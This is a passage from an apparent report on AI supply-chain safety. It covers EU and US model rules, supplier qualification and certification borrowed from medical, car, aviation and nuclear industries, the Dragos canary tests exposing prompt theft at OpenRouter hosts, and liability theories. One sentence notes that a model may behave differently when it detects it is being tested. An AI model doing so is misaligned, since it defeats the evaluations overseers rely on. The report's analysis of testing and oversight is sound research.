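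Since 2 August, the Commission can demand information from model providers, test their models, order them to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can test models before their release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but none of that money goes to an injured user. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These powers don't cover an intermediary that isn't a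 model provider.

### The pending US bills

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Act's roles. Teichmann describes a system in which existing laws place responsibility mainly on the businesses that use AI, and those businesses press their suppliers for documents and indemnities. Three major proposals in Congress would add federal rules for the most advanced models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. None of the provisions that Transformer describes gives a relay,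 router or panel operator duties of its own. They would affect an intermediary mainly when the government blocked a model in its pool. If the SAFE AI Act became law, someone injured by a model's unintended action might be able to sue the developer even if a router had picked that model. Whether a wrong answer counts as an "action" would depend on the bill's exact wording.

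## Supplier qualification: choosing and checking those who supply

Makers of medical devices and cars also depend on parts that other companies design and build. To keep bad parts out of their products, they use supplier qualification, which means checking and approving a supplier before buying from it and rechecking it afterwards. The EU AI Act will require a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but that agreement would cover only part of this work.

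Suppose a company makes insulin pumps and buys the small motor that pushes out the insulin. It first writes down what the motor must do, such as keep within 1% of the set speed for five years. It then visits the supplier's factory, looks at its records and tests sample motors. If the results are good enough, the company puts the supplier on its approved list. It then inspects some of the motors in each delivery, and the supplier must tell the company before changing the design, the material or the factory. The company reviews the supplier's record every year or so, and stops buying if the motors get worse and the supplier can't fix them.

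### Purchasing controls for medical devices

In the United States, much of this is law for medical devices. Since 2 February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration's quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. Clause 7.4, on purchasing, requires a device maker to choose suppliers by their ability to meet its requirements, their past performance, the effect of the part on the device, and the risk of the device itself. The maker must also plan how to monitor and re-evaluate suppliers, and must verify what they deliver, with more verification for riskier parts and weaker suppliers.

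Where applicable, the maker also needs a written agreement that the supplier will notify it *before* making any change that affects whether the part still meets the requirements. The FDA's previous regulation called for a similar agreement "where possible", since some suppliers refuse to sign one. A maker that learns of a change has to work out how it affects the device.

A company that buys a part still has a duty to control its quality. ISO 13485 states that a company remains responsible for any process it outsources. The FDA's regulation encourages firms that make only components to follow it, but doesn't apply to them. The pump company therefore can't excuse a bad motor by saying that quality control was the motor maker's job.

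These rules would apply to the health app if its dosage feature made it a medical device. The router would then be one of the app company's suppliers, and the company would need a documented reason for approving it. That would be hard to give for an automatic router whose pool of models keeps changing. OpenRouter's disclaimers wouldn't reduce the app company's duty, and because OpenRouter promises very little, the company would have to do more of the checking itself.

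### Part approval in car making

Carmakers impose similar rules by contract. Most require their suppliers to follow IATF 16949, a quality standard for the industry, and many use the Production Part Approval Process, which the Automotive Industry Action Group publishes. (Some parts also need approval from a government authority, which is a separate matter.)

Before regular deliveries start, the supplier makes a trial batch at the factory with the tools and workers it will use for real production. The batch normally takes one to eight hours to make and contains at least 300 consecutive parts. The supplier measures samples from it and prepares up to 18 items for the carmaker, including the design records, an analysis of how the part could fail, test results and a signed declaration that the part meets the requirements. The carmaker can approve the part, reject it, or approve it for a limited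 time or quantity while the supplier fixes a problem.

The batch has to come from the real production line because a handmade prototype may be better than what the factory will ship. For the same reason, the supplier must notify the carmaker, and usually get a new approval, before it changes a material, moves production to another plant or replaces one of its own suppliers. Restarting tools that have been idle for a year also counts as a change.

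Under IATF 16949, a parts maker usually stays responsible for monitoring a supplier that its customer chose. If a carmaker tells a seat manufacturer whose motors to use, the seat manufacturer still has to check the motors, unless their contract assigns that job to someone else. OpenRouter's standard terms instead leave the customer to evaluate the models.

### The Boeing 787 battery

Companies can have approved suppliers at every level and still miss a dangerous part. On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at Boston's Logan airport. Nine days later, a battery in another 787 overheated on a flight in Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet for about three months.

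Boeing had hired the French company Thales to supply the electrical system that included the battery. Thales bought the battery from GS Yuasa, a Japanese firm that made the cells. Boeing was supposed to oversee Thales, Thales to oversee GS Yuasa, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to oversee Boeing.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2014), in *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire*, found that one cell had short-circuited internally and that the heat had spread to its neighbours. Its investigators visited GS Yuasa's factory and saw that welding produced debris that could get into the cells. Inspection after assembly couldn't reliably detect this debris or wrinkles in the cells' windings, either of which can cause a short circuit. The fire had done too much damage for investigators to tell what caused this one. The board concluded that none of the three layers of oversight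 had ensured that the factory followed established industry practice.

The board mainly criticized the design. Boeing had assumed that a short circuit would make only one cell release smoke, without a fire, so it didn't require the battery to withstand anything worse. The FAA missed the problem. GS Yuasa had tested a short circuit, but on a battery that differed from the final version and not under the most severe conditions possible in service. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. By that estimate, the fleet should have had at most 0.01 such events in its first 100,000 hours, but it had two in less time than that.

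An app company that relies on a developer's safety report while its host runs a lower-precision copy of the model is likewise relying on a test of a different version. In its repair, Boeing improved the battery and also put it in a steel box that vents smoke outside the plane, so that a failed cell would do less harm. A health app that checks every dose against a table is similarly protected, because the check works no matter which model made the mistake or why.

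### The Dragos tests and OpenRouter's response

The canary tests that led OpenRouter to drop three hosts ran from July to November 2026. The security firm Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and unique login keys to an empty Amazon cloud account, so any use of a link or key would reveal which prompt had leaked. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reported three breached hosts, stolen prompts and ignored "zero data retention" settings, which are supposed to stop a host from storing a request.

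None of the three hosts knew it had been breached until the researchers told it. The earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, in late October, the attacker stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The host had rejected some of those requests before they reached a model, so the attacker was apparently copying traffic as it came in. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' requests.

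*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that some of the requests stolen at the other two hosts carried the zero-retention setting. A host could delete every prompt after answering it, and an intruder could still read them all as they arrive. An app company that wants privacy therefore has to ask about the host's security as well as its retention policy.

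#### Leaks without a break-in

Some sellers on a marketplace for model access offered the lowest prices, logged the requests they received and took their contents. One of the planted keys had reached the marketplace through a separate router, whose operator was passing on some of its traffic without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it couldn't identify, along with a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, The Hacker News reports.

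One Chinese AI lab, which Dragos doesn't name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. The share was higher, about two-thirds, among prompts the researchers had marked as not to be collected or retained. Prompts sent to American hosts that resell the lab's models also reached the lab.

The Chinese developer MiniMax described something similar in a notice on 24 November. Its security monitoring had copied links from some forwarded requests, including requests with the zero-retention setting, and had automatically opened some of those links. MiniMax said it had turned this off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. It found no sign that anyone outside the company had received prompts or answers, apart from the visits to the links.

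#### Were the breached hosts the ones OpenRouter removed?

The three hosts whose removal OpenRouter announced on 22 November may not be the three that attackers had breached. Dragos has not named the breached hosts, and OpenRouter had not named the removed ones by 1 December.

The partial evidence suggests the two groups overlap but aren't the same. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) says the removed hosts were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala, relying on a social media post for the names. Phala did have a breach. It sells hosting in sealed hardware that should have protected the prompts, but the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Atlas Cloud resells MiniMax's models and has told users of three of those models to treat any password they sent as exposed. That warning fits MiniMax opening links at least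 as well as it fits a break-in at Atlas Cloud.

Another host, Together AI, isn't on Miller's list but has disclosed a theft of prompts. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that an AI agent writing code for Together published a credential by mistake. An intruder used it to download samples of customers' prompts, which Together had collected for testing, mostly on four days in June and July. The samples contained five decoy credentials from security researchers. Together may therefore be one of Dragos's three. If it is, and if Miller's list is right, OpenRouter kept at least one breached host and removed at least one that Dragos hadn't counted as breached. This wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, since a host that explains and fixes a leak may be a better supplier than one that ignores its own privacy policy.

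#### What OpenRouter promised to check

OpenRouter removed the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some because Dragos had flagged their hosts and the rest as a precaution. It notified every customer who might have been affected and linked to notices from Novita, Phala and Together. On 23 November the list had also included Atlas Cloud, according to *OpenRouter 下架三家服务商、撤销 125 个端点零数据留存资格* (杨, 2026).

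OpenRouter is checking whether hosts forward requests. It is also adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously, which implies that it had not been doing so before. It will require "appropriate assurances and validation" before an endpoint can get the label back, but it hasn't published what a host must show to pass.

This was a failure of confidentiality, not of a model's alignment. The coding agent at Together did do something its users didn't want, but it wasn't the model that answered customers. The published findings don't show that any customer received a false or harmful answer because of the leaks. The hidden tokens could have changed some answers, but Dragos's findings don't establish that they did.

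The case matters for alignment because OpenRouter let customers choose hosts based on a promise it had not adequately tested. A host's promise to run a certain model, or to run it at full precision, could be just as unreliable. Those promises are easier to test in one respect, because the buyer can compare the answers it receives with the real model's. A leak becomes visible only when someone uses what they stole. Dragos would have missed a more patient thief, so three is the minimum number of breached hosts.

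### Applying the cycle to models

The health app company could qualify its models much as the pump company qualifies its motors. It would approve each combination of model version, host and host settings.

| Step | What the health app company would do |
|---|---|
| Set requirements | State the highest acceptable rate of wrong doses, the numerical precision, and whether a host may store or forward requests |
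| Assess the supplier | Find out who runs the machines, how they are secured and whether another company is behind them |
| Test samples | Send dosage questions to each model at each host, by the same route as real questions |
| Approve | Put the exact version and host on the router's allowed list |
| Inspect deliveries | Check each dose against a table, and mix test questions into normal traffic |
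| Require notice of changes | Get a promise of warning before new weights, precision, filters or hidden instructions |
| Recheck | Repeat the tests on a schedule and after every known change |
| Remove | Decide in advance which results will suspend or exclude a host |

#### Tests for each model and host

The app company should test through the router, with its own instructions and filters in place, just as a sample in car making has to come from the real production line. A good result from the developer's own API is weak evidence about a host whose copy scores 15 points lower. Dragos recommends checking that privacy settings change where requests go, and the same check would show whether a list of allowed models works. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* points out, for example, that switching off training in OpenRouter's account settings excludes hosts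 that train on customers' data but not hosts that only keep it.

As with detecting a substituted model, the number of test questions needed depends on how rare an error the company wants to rule out. If n independent questions produce no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 questions and 0.1% for 3,000. The result applies only to questions like those in the test, so questions about adult patients would provide little evidence about doses for children.

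#### Fixed versions and silent updates

An approval is of little use if the model can change under the same name. Choosing a dated version solves part of this problem, but the host can still change its software or the model's numerical precision. A closed model's developer may also retire the version, so the company needs enough warning to qualify a new one before that happens.

The company can't rely solely on suppliers to give notice of changes, since a supplier may not know that something has changed. It could ask the same few hundred questions every week and investigate any shift in the answers that is larger than chance would explain. Checking only every few months would be too infrequent, as audits of relays found large changes within three weeks. GCSCC, a cyber security research centre at the University of Oxford, argues that organisations should assess the risks in their AI supply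 chains continuously.

Somebody also has to act on the results. Teemoon had been reviewing the software of NEAR AI, a host that uses sealed hardware. In August it noted that certain control functions had no password, and in September that a single piece of software protected them from outside requests. In early November an attacker found a flaw in that software and used one of the functions to run malicious code. According to Miller, teemoon later wrote that its audits had "recorded the open door" but missed both steps of the attack. A car parts maker with a finding like that would normally have to say who would fix it and by when.

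#### When to remove a host

A company that sets its limits before a problem occurs will find it harder to make excuses for a cheap supplier. The health app company might suspend a host after one confirmed tenfold dose, or if the host's test score fell 5 percentage points below the developer's. It might permanently remove a host that secretly forwarded requests.

A buyer can penalize a poor supplier without removing it. Some carmakers use "controlled shipping", which requires an inspection of every part before it leaves the factory, sometimes by an outside firm at the supplier's expense. A router could likewise stop sending medical questions to a host but keep sending it requests for poems. OpenRouter imposed a penalty of this kind when it took a label away from an endpoint.

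The company should also qualify at least two hosts. If it has qualified only one, removing that host will take the app offline, and the company will be tempted to put it back too soon or to let a fallback list pick an untested replacement.

### Whether anyone could do this for hundreds of models

OpenRouter advertises more than 600 models at more than 80 hosts, according to Rašić, and new ones arrive all the time. A carmaker can spend months approving a part it will buy for years, but a model may be out of date before such an approval is finished. Customers also have little power over their suppliers. According to a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, they may lack both the contractual leverage and the technical visibility to check companies further up the chain, so trust "is frequently assumed rather than verified".

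These are good reasons not to copy the car industry's paperwork, but weaker reasons not to test. Software can submit the questions and check the doses against a table. At €0.002 per answer, the price in the earlier example, 3,000 questions cost €6. If the health app company used three models at two hosts each, a full round would cost €36. A marketplace with 3,000 endpoints would pay €18,000 a round, or a little under €1 million a year if it tested every endpoint weekly. It could cut that bill a great deal by giving most endpoints a short test and saving the long one for those whose hosts want to receive medical or legal questions. ISO 13485 already allows this, because it ties the amount of checking to the risk.

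Visiting hosts and examining their security is slower and harder to automate. Here too a marketplace has an advantage, because there are only about 80 hosts and one assessment can serve all its customers. The marketplace also has more leverage than its customers. Miller reports that Phala got most of its traffic from OpenRouter, 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, until it stopped on 11 November. A host in that position has a strong reason to let OpenRouter inspect it, while a start-up with a health app that asked to do the same would probably not get a reply.

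Sampling can find a host that gets one dose in a hundred wrong, but ruling out an error that occurs once in ten million answers would take about 30 million realistic questions for each endpoint. Nobody will do that for a model that may be replaced next month. To catch errors that rare, the app company has to check the doses in the answers themselves.

Grading by risk also requires knowing which questions are risky. A router that rates each message separately often fails to identify them. The health app company knows its users' questions are risky because nearly all of them are about medicine, so it could restrict all its traffic to endpoints that have passed the long test.

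## Component certification: what an approved part does and does not prove

The long test would cost each app company less if one approval could serve many buyers. Other industries do this through component certification, which formally confirms that a part meets a stated standard under stated conditions. If models were certified this way, a health app company could look for a certificate instead of asking each model 3,000 dosage questions itself. But buyers of certified aircraft equipment, car electronics and industrial parts still have a good deal of checking to do.

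### Aircraft equipment

The FAA sets minimum performance standards, called Technical Standard Orders, for many kinds of aircraft equipment. To get approval, a manufacturer tests its article, declares that it meets the standard and sends the FAA the evidence. If the FAA accepts the design and the factory's quality system, the manufacturer may mark every article with the standard's number. According to the FAA's *Technical Standard Order Program* (2017), the mark doesn't mean that the article meets the safety rules for an aircraft, or that anyone may install it in one.

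An installer needs a second approval to use an approved part in an aircraft. Under the FAA's *Installation of TSOA Articles and LODA Appliances* (2011), the installer can reuse data from the first approval where it covers the same requirement, but has to supply the remaining data.

The manufacturer must give the installer instructions and limitations, including the versions of other equipment that work with the article. If it hasn't shown that the article will do its job once installed, it must list the tests the installer still has to run. For articles that contain software, it should also supply and maintain a list of known, unresolved problems. Before the FAA approves the article, the manufacturer must fix any problem that could affect safety.

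The FAA can approve part of a system. In one of its examples, a company makes only the antenna of a collision-warning system, designed to work with one model of another company's computer. The installer has to show that the two work together. If it isn't obvious that such an article is incomplete, the manufacturer should mark it "INCOMP".

Manufacturers may make minor changes to an approved part without a new approval, as long as they show that it still meets the standard. Such a change can still matter in a particular aircraft, and a new software version number may be the only visible sign of it. The FAA therefore expects the company that holds the installation approval to assess each change and keep a list of the versions it has accepted. An app company does much the same when it lists exact dated model versions in its router settings.

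If a company other than the manufacturer alters an approved part, the part must be permanently marked as modified. By analogy, a host that lowered a model's numerical precision could no longer sell it under the developer's name alone.

Each approval holder is responsible for what its approval covers. The manufacturer answers for whether the article, including any parts bought from others, meets the standard, and must report defects that could cause fires or other listed dangers. The holder of the installation approval answers for whether the aircraft is safe with the article installed.

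### Car parts built for an assumed vehicle

A chip maker often doesn't know which car its chip will end up in. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, calls a part developed this way a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes what the vehicle will look like and what it will require of the part, and develops the part to fit those assumptions. It passes them on in a safety manual, which the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, defines as the constraints and required activities for using the part. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a vehicle system, then has to confirm that the assumptions are true for that system.

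Texas Instruments lists five assumptions for one of its chips, including that the integrator will stay within the recommended operating conditions and control the chip through one particular interface. It warns that if a customer can't meet an assumption, some of the gaps "may be unresolvable at the system level". Microchip, another chip maker, requires integrators to fulfil all its assumptions.

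A worked example comes from Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, who developed software that moves the lifting arm of a construction machine to a preset position. They required the arm to stop within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of that position. The software itself adds an error of up to 0.01 radians, so the result also depends on other companies' parts:

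0.02 (angle sensor) + 0.01 (arm movement) + 0.01 (software) = 0.04

If a buyer fitted a sensor accurate only to 0.05 radians, the arm could stop 0.07 radians from the right place, even though the software worked as specified.

The team then used the software in two machines. The larger one works on closed sites at jobs that need little precision, so a misplaced arm wasn't a safety problem. The smaller one often works outside construction sites at jobs that need precision, so it needed a better sensor and a check that nothing had accidentally changed the stored position. The same part had different hazards in each machine, and its supplier could not have determined them alone.

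ISO 26262 doesn't require a government to approve each part. Texas Instruments (2020) had outside experts certify its development processes, and one family of its chips was assessed at D, the strictest of the standard's four ratings, for protection against design errors. A buyer who noticed only the D would overrate the chips, because Texas Instruments says they can reach only B for random hardware faults, and only if the customer adds suitable safeguards, such as software that cross-checks results.

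### Ordinary parts in nuclear plants and medical devices

US nuclear rules call a part that was not designed for safety work a "commercial grade item", and a company can use one in a safety role only after a process called dedication. Under eCFR's *§ 21.3 Definitions*, the company first identifies the part's critical characteristics, the properties that give reasonable assurance it will do its safety job. For a pressure switch, one might be the pressure at which it trips. The buyer or an outside specialist then checks these characteristics after delivery and, if necessary, also visits the factory or reviews the part's past performance.

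The plant operator, the part's manufacturer or a third party can carry out the dedication. Whoever does so must evaluate any departure from the requirements, report defects and keep records that others can audit. The rules for nuclear power plants exclude a part from dedication if any of its critical characteristics can't be verified without inspections during design and manufacture.

A certificate can help with dedication but doesn't replace it. *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items*, a guide from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), accepts independent certificates under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics, as meeting the requirements "in part". The NRC says the certificate supports one critical characteristic, dependability, so someone still has to check the others.

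Medical device makers face the same problem when they use general-purpose software, such as an operating system. FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) explains that the device maker usually gives up control over how the software is developed but stays responsible for the device's safety. The nonbinding guidance recommends recording the software's exact version, its configuration, its links to other software and its known defects. A maker that allows several versions should validate the device with each one. Ideally, the device checks at start-up that it has the right software and shuts down safely if it doesn't.

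| Field | Who approves the part | Main evidence | Who answers for the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | FAA | Manufacturer's tests and quality system | Holder of the installation approval |
| Cars | Supplier, often with outside assessors | Development records, analysis and tests | Integrator |
| Nuclear power | Whoever carries out the dedication | Checks of critical characteristics after delivery | Whoever carried out the dedication |
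| Medical devices | Nobody separately; the FDA reviews the device | Device maker's risk assessment and tests | Device maker |

In each field, evidence about a part holds only under stated conditions, and somebody has to show that those conditions exist where the part will work. That is usually the company that builds the finished system. In the dosage example, the developer would answer for its claims about the model, and the app company would answer for using that model to give doses. (Who pays an injured user is a separate matter, which depends on liability law.)

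### Whether this works for models

A part can be certified only if it is clear what the part should do. FAA's *Technical Standard Orders (TSO)* states that the agency issues letters of design approval, the form of approval it gives foreign manufacturers, only for kinds of article that have a published standard. Nobody could write a standard for everything a general-purpose model does. A standard for one task is more realistic, such as requiring the model, when asked the adult dose of any of 200 listed medicines, to give one within the licensed range or decline to answer. Some of a router's duties are even easier to specify. A rule never to send a question to a model outside a given list is as clear as the required speed of a motor, but a rule to send medical questions to a suitable model would first need a definition of "suitable".

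The conditions of use are harder to list. Neumann and Singh describe how retrieved documents, system prompts, stored user preferences, safety filters and formatting rules can each change what a model does, and can reinforce or cancel one another. Most of the component audits they surveyed changed one component and left the others the same. Audits of whole applications could detect a failure but often could not identify which interaction had caused it.

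A certificate can avoid some of this difficulty by covering only one exact arrangement, much as Texas Instruments limits its safety analysis to typical applications. That could work for a health app with fixed instructions, but it would work badly for an agent, because an agent may choose its tools while it runs and nobody knows the full arrangement in advance. Nobody can control what users will type, either.

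A certified model also has to stay the same after approval. Even if the weights don't change, a host can change the model's settings, or a closed model's developer can change the filters around it. Signed records and attested hardware could solve much of this problem, but few hosts can currently prove what they are running.

A deeper problem is that tests predict a model's behaviour less reliably than a motor's. If a motor runs well at 0°C and at 40°C, it will very probably run well at 20°C. A model that gives the right dose for a child of four and a child of six may still get it wrong for a child of five, or for one of the same children if the parent words the question differently. Unlike a motor, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

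If safety depends on a model never giving a dose ten times too high, that is a critical characteristic, and no practical number of test questions can verify it. A rule like the nuclear exclusion would make the model unacceptable for that job. The model could be acceptable in an app that checks every dose against a table, because the table would then perform the safety function, and a pharmacist can verify it line by line.

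### What buyers have now

The system card, a report in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards, is the document most like a certificate. Some cards are long and report failures openly. But the developer writes the card, chooses the tests, and usually runs them with its own settings and filters. An app company that treats the card as a certificate assumes that the results still hold when a third party hosts the model, the app adds its own instructions, and a router applies a privacy filter. The card rarely contains evidence for that, and it doesn't normally cover how the model behaves when it continues another model's conversation or merges other models' drafts.

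Safety frameworks are even further from what the app company needs. These policies set out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what protections it will add if it finds them. They mostly concern extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a developer could follow its framework and still release a model that handles doses poorly. The framework also governs the developer's decisions, so it wouldn't bind a router or an independent host.

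Independent testers have less reason to flatter a model, and their results are the best of these documents for comparing models. But each result applies only to the version and setup tested. A government institute, for example, may have tested a model before release with safeguards that later changed. For a company that mixes models, the main gap is that testers usually report on each model separately, and models that are acceptable alone can still fail in combination.

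Of the four, only management-system certificates involve formal certification. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside auditor checks whether an organisation has suitable procedures for managing its AI, such as assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. The certificate doesn't cover the accuracy of any model, so a router's operator could hold one and still send dosage questions to the cheapest model. Texas Instruments' development processes have a similar certificate, but it is accompanied by a chip assessment and a list of assumptions.

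### What a usable certificate would contain

A certificate for the dosage feature could borrow from all of these fields. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Use covered | Adult doses of 200 listed medicines, in English |
| Version | Code computed from the weights file, or the developer's dated version |
| Host settings | Named host, 16-bit precision, reasoning switched on |
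| Required filters | Check of every dose against a named table; no filter that removes ages |
| Tested instructions | Exact text of the app's system prompt |
| Tools | Read-only access to one medicines database; no web search |
| Permitted fallbacks | One other certified model; if it is unavailable, no dose |
| Test result | 3,000 questions sent through the router, no tenfold errors |
| Known problems | Sometimes confuses two medicines with similar names |
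| Expiry | After 90 days, or when any other entry changes |

The list of known problems is borrowed from aviation, and the version and configuration details from medical software. The expiry date is not from aviation, where an authorisation lasts until the holder gives it up or the FAA ends it. An open-ended authorisation makes sense for an aircraft seat, but relays have changed noticeably within three weeks.

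No single company could vouch for every entry, because the developer knows the model's version and its problems, the host knows its own settings, and the app company knows its own instructions. An independent laboratory could run the test and combine the companies' statements. Developers of closed models may not want to show customers how they trained and tested them. The FDA handles a similar problem by letting a software supplier send confidential details directly to the agency in a "master file". An AI developer could do the same with a regulator or a laboratory.

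The certificate should be machine-readable, so that the router could check that the model, host and settings match a valid certificate before sending each question. If nothing matched, the app would tell the user to ask a pharmacist, much as the medical device shuts down when it detects the wrong software. The check would also stop a fallback list from bringing in an untested model unnoticed. However, it would only be as good as the host's evidence about what it was running.

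The number of certificates grows quickly when models work together. If five approved models are each available from two hosts, a router that picks one model per question needs 10 certificates. A panel that can use any three of the five needs 80, because there are 10 possible line-ups and each has eight combinations of hosts. Changing the instructions for merging the answers would require retesting all 80. Certification is therefore practical for a router with a short list or a panel with fixed members. An automatic router that can choose from hundreds of models would have to limit certified uses to a small part of its pool.

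### The danger of false confidence

Certificates can make buyers careless. A start-up might see the word "certified", skip its own tests and drop the dose table to save money. Developers might train their models on questions like those in the test, which would raise scores without making real answers safer. Approval at several levels also didn't keep the dangerous battery out of the Boeing 787.

Even an accurate certificate can sound more reassuring than it should. A component that makes no tenfold dosing errors on 3,000 test questions could still have a true rate of such errors of almost 0.1%. In an app that gives 10,000 doses a day, that would mean up to ten dangerous answers daily.

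Supporters of certification can reply that without it, most buyers wouldn't run careful tests. They would rely on a model's name, price and leaderboard rank, which are less informative and don't expire. Certificates can also include their limits, as with the aircraft part marked "INCOMP". If maintenance leaves an aircraft article no longer meeting its standard, the FAA requires whoever did the work to remove or obliterate its nameplate. A router could likewise withdraw a model's certified status within seconds of a change in its settings.

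This reply is convincing for the entries that software can check, such as the version, the host and the permitted fallbacks, because a router that enforces them protects even a buyer who forgets them. It is less convincing for the test result, because the app company has to judge whether its users' questions resemble the ones in the test. If the certificate covered only adult doses, for example, the app would have to ask for the patient's age before requesting a dose from any model.

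## Where safety duties should sit: the arguments

The duty to ask a patient's age is easy to place, because only the app company talks to the patient. Most duties are harder to place. For example, a developer could train its model to make fewer dosing errors, a router could screen for them, and a pharmacist at the app company could catch those that remain. Views differ on who should answer for any resulting harm: the developer, the intermediary, the app company, all of them jointly, or whichever company can't produce its records.

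### The least-cost avoider

Economists who study accident law often look for the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the idea famous. If that party has to pay for the harm, it will prevent the harm whenever that costs less than paying, and nobody else has to spend more to do the same job.

Suppose wrong doses that pass through one router cause an expected loss of $100,000 a month. The figures here are invented.

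| Measure | Monthly cost | Loss removed if used alone | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer fixes the model | $80,000 | $50,000 (50%) | −$30,000 |
| Router screens questions and answers | $10,000 | $40,000 (40%) | $30,000 |
| Application company has people review answers | $30,000 | $45,000 (45%) | $15,000 |

The router's screen has the largest net benefit of any measure used alone. The developer's fix removes the most harm but costs more than it saves. Review saves more than it costs when used alone, but not once the screen is running. If each measure removes a fixed percentage of the remaining loss, the screen leaves $60,000 in losses, and review would cost $30,000 to remove $27,000 of that.

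If 20 intermediaries with the same loss all use this model, one fix serves them all, costing each $4,000 and halving its loss to $50,000. The screen then removes another $20,000 for $10,000, so it is still worthwhile. Review would cost more than the $13,500 it would remove from the remaining $30,000. With the fix and the screen, each intermediary's costs and losses total $44,000 a month, compared with $70,000 for the screen alone.

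If the screens are already running, the fix pays for itself once three intermediaries share it. But no single intermediary would spend $80,000 on it, and competitors may not manage to split the cost. A developer that had to pay for all 20 intermediaries' losses would make the fix at once. The intermediaries would then have less reason to pay for their screens, unless the developer could require the screens by contract.

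Hardly anyone knows the percentages for real systems, so a court looking for the least-cost avoider would often have to guess. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and found that most argue for their mechanisms without measuring them. The studies are especially vague about human review, which many recommend without specifying who does it, what evidence the reviewers see and whether they can overrule the system.

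### An economic model of who should pay

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, built a mathematical model of a professional, such as a doctor, who uses one developer's AI. The professional chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm a client, and the AI advises on whether the risk is worth taking. With probability ρ, the advice is reliable and therefore correct. Otherwise it is no better than a coin toss, so overall it is right with probability

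(1 + ρ)/2

The developer can spend money to raise ρ, but the professional can't see whether it has done so. The professional can pay to check the advice, which exposes some but not all hallucinations. If the client is harmed, the professional's reputation suffers some damage.

If the professional must compensate the client, they bear the full cost of a mistake, so they check the advice exactly as much as is worthwhile. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because buyers won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see. If the developer must compensate the client instead, it has a reason to invest in accuracy, but a professional with little reputation to lose will follow encouraging advice without checking it.

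De Chiara and colleagues find that liability for the professional can work better only if checking is worth its cost and the technology is moderately reliable. With the illustrative numbers behind their chart of industry profits, that means a reliability (ρ) of about 14% to 65%. At 65%, the advice is right about 83% of the time. Below this range, nobody would use the AI for such a risky decision. The developer should be liable above it, and also whenever the risky option would be worth taking even without advice.

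The result changes if buyers can see how accurate the AI is. A developer can then charge more for a better product, and making the professional liable gives the best outcome overall. This suggests that reliable certificates and public test results would strengthen the case for making the application company liable.

The model doesn't include routers or hosts, and it assumes everyone can pay. An app company whose pharmacist checks each answer is in much the same position as the professional. A company that uses an automatic router is worse off, because it may not know which model will answer, let alone how reliable it is.

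### The model developer answers

The argument for the developer can be set out in four steps.

1. Only the developer can correct a fault in a model for everyone who uses it.
2. It knows the most about how it trained and tested the model.
3. Customers can't see how careful it was, so they can't reward it for taking more care.
4. It should therefore pay for the harm its model causes, as the makers of other products do.

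The first step is weaker for an open-weight model, because copies that others have already downloaded don't change.

Some members of the European Parliament hold roughly this view. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, saying of exploding phone chargers that "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The developer made the die, so it can answer for the kinds of harm it should have foreseen, even though it didn't choose the side that came up.

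In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm regardless of fault. Many of a model's benefits go to people who never pay the developer. A developer that paid for all the harm but received only part of the benefit would hold back useful features. For example, it would stop its model from writing code that a criminal could misuse, even if the person asking was probably harmless. If it had to pay for every wrong dose, it might also block all questions about doses, even from nurses who would have checked the answer. A general subsidy wouldn't solve this, since the developer could take the money and still block the risky feature.

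#### The case for negligence

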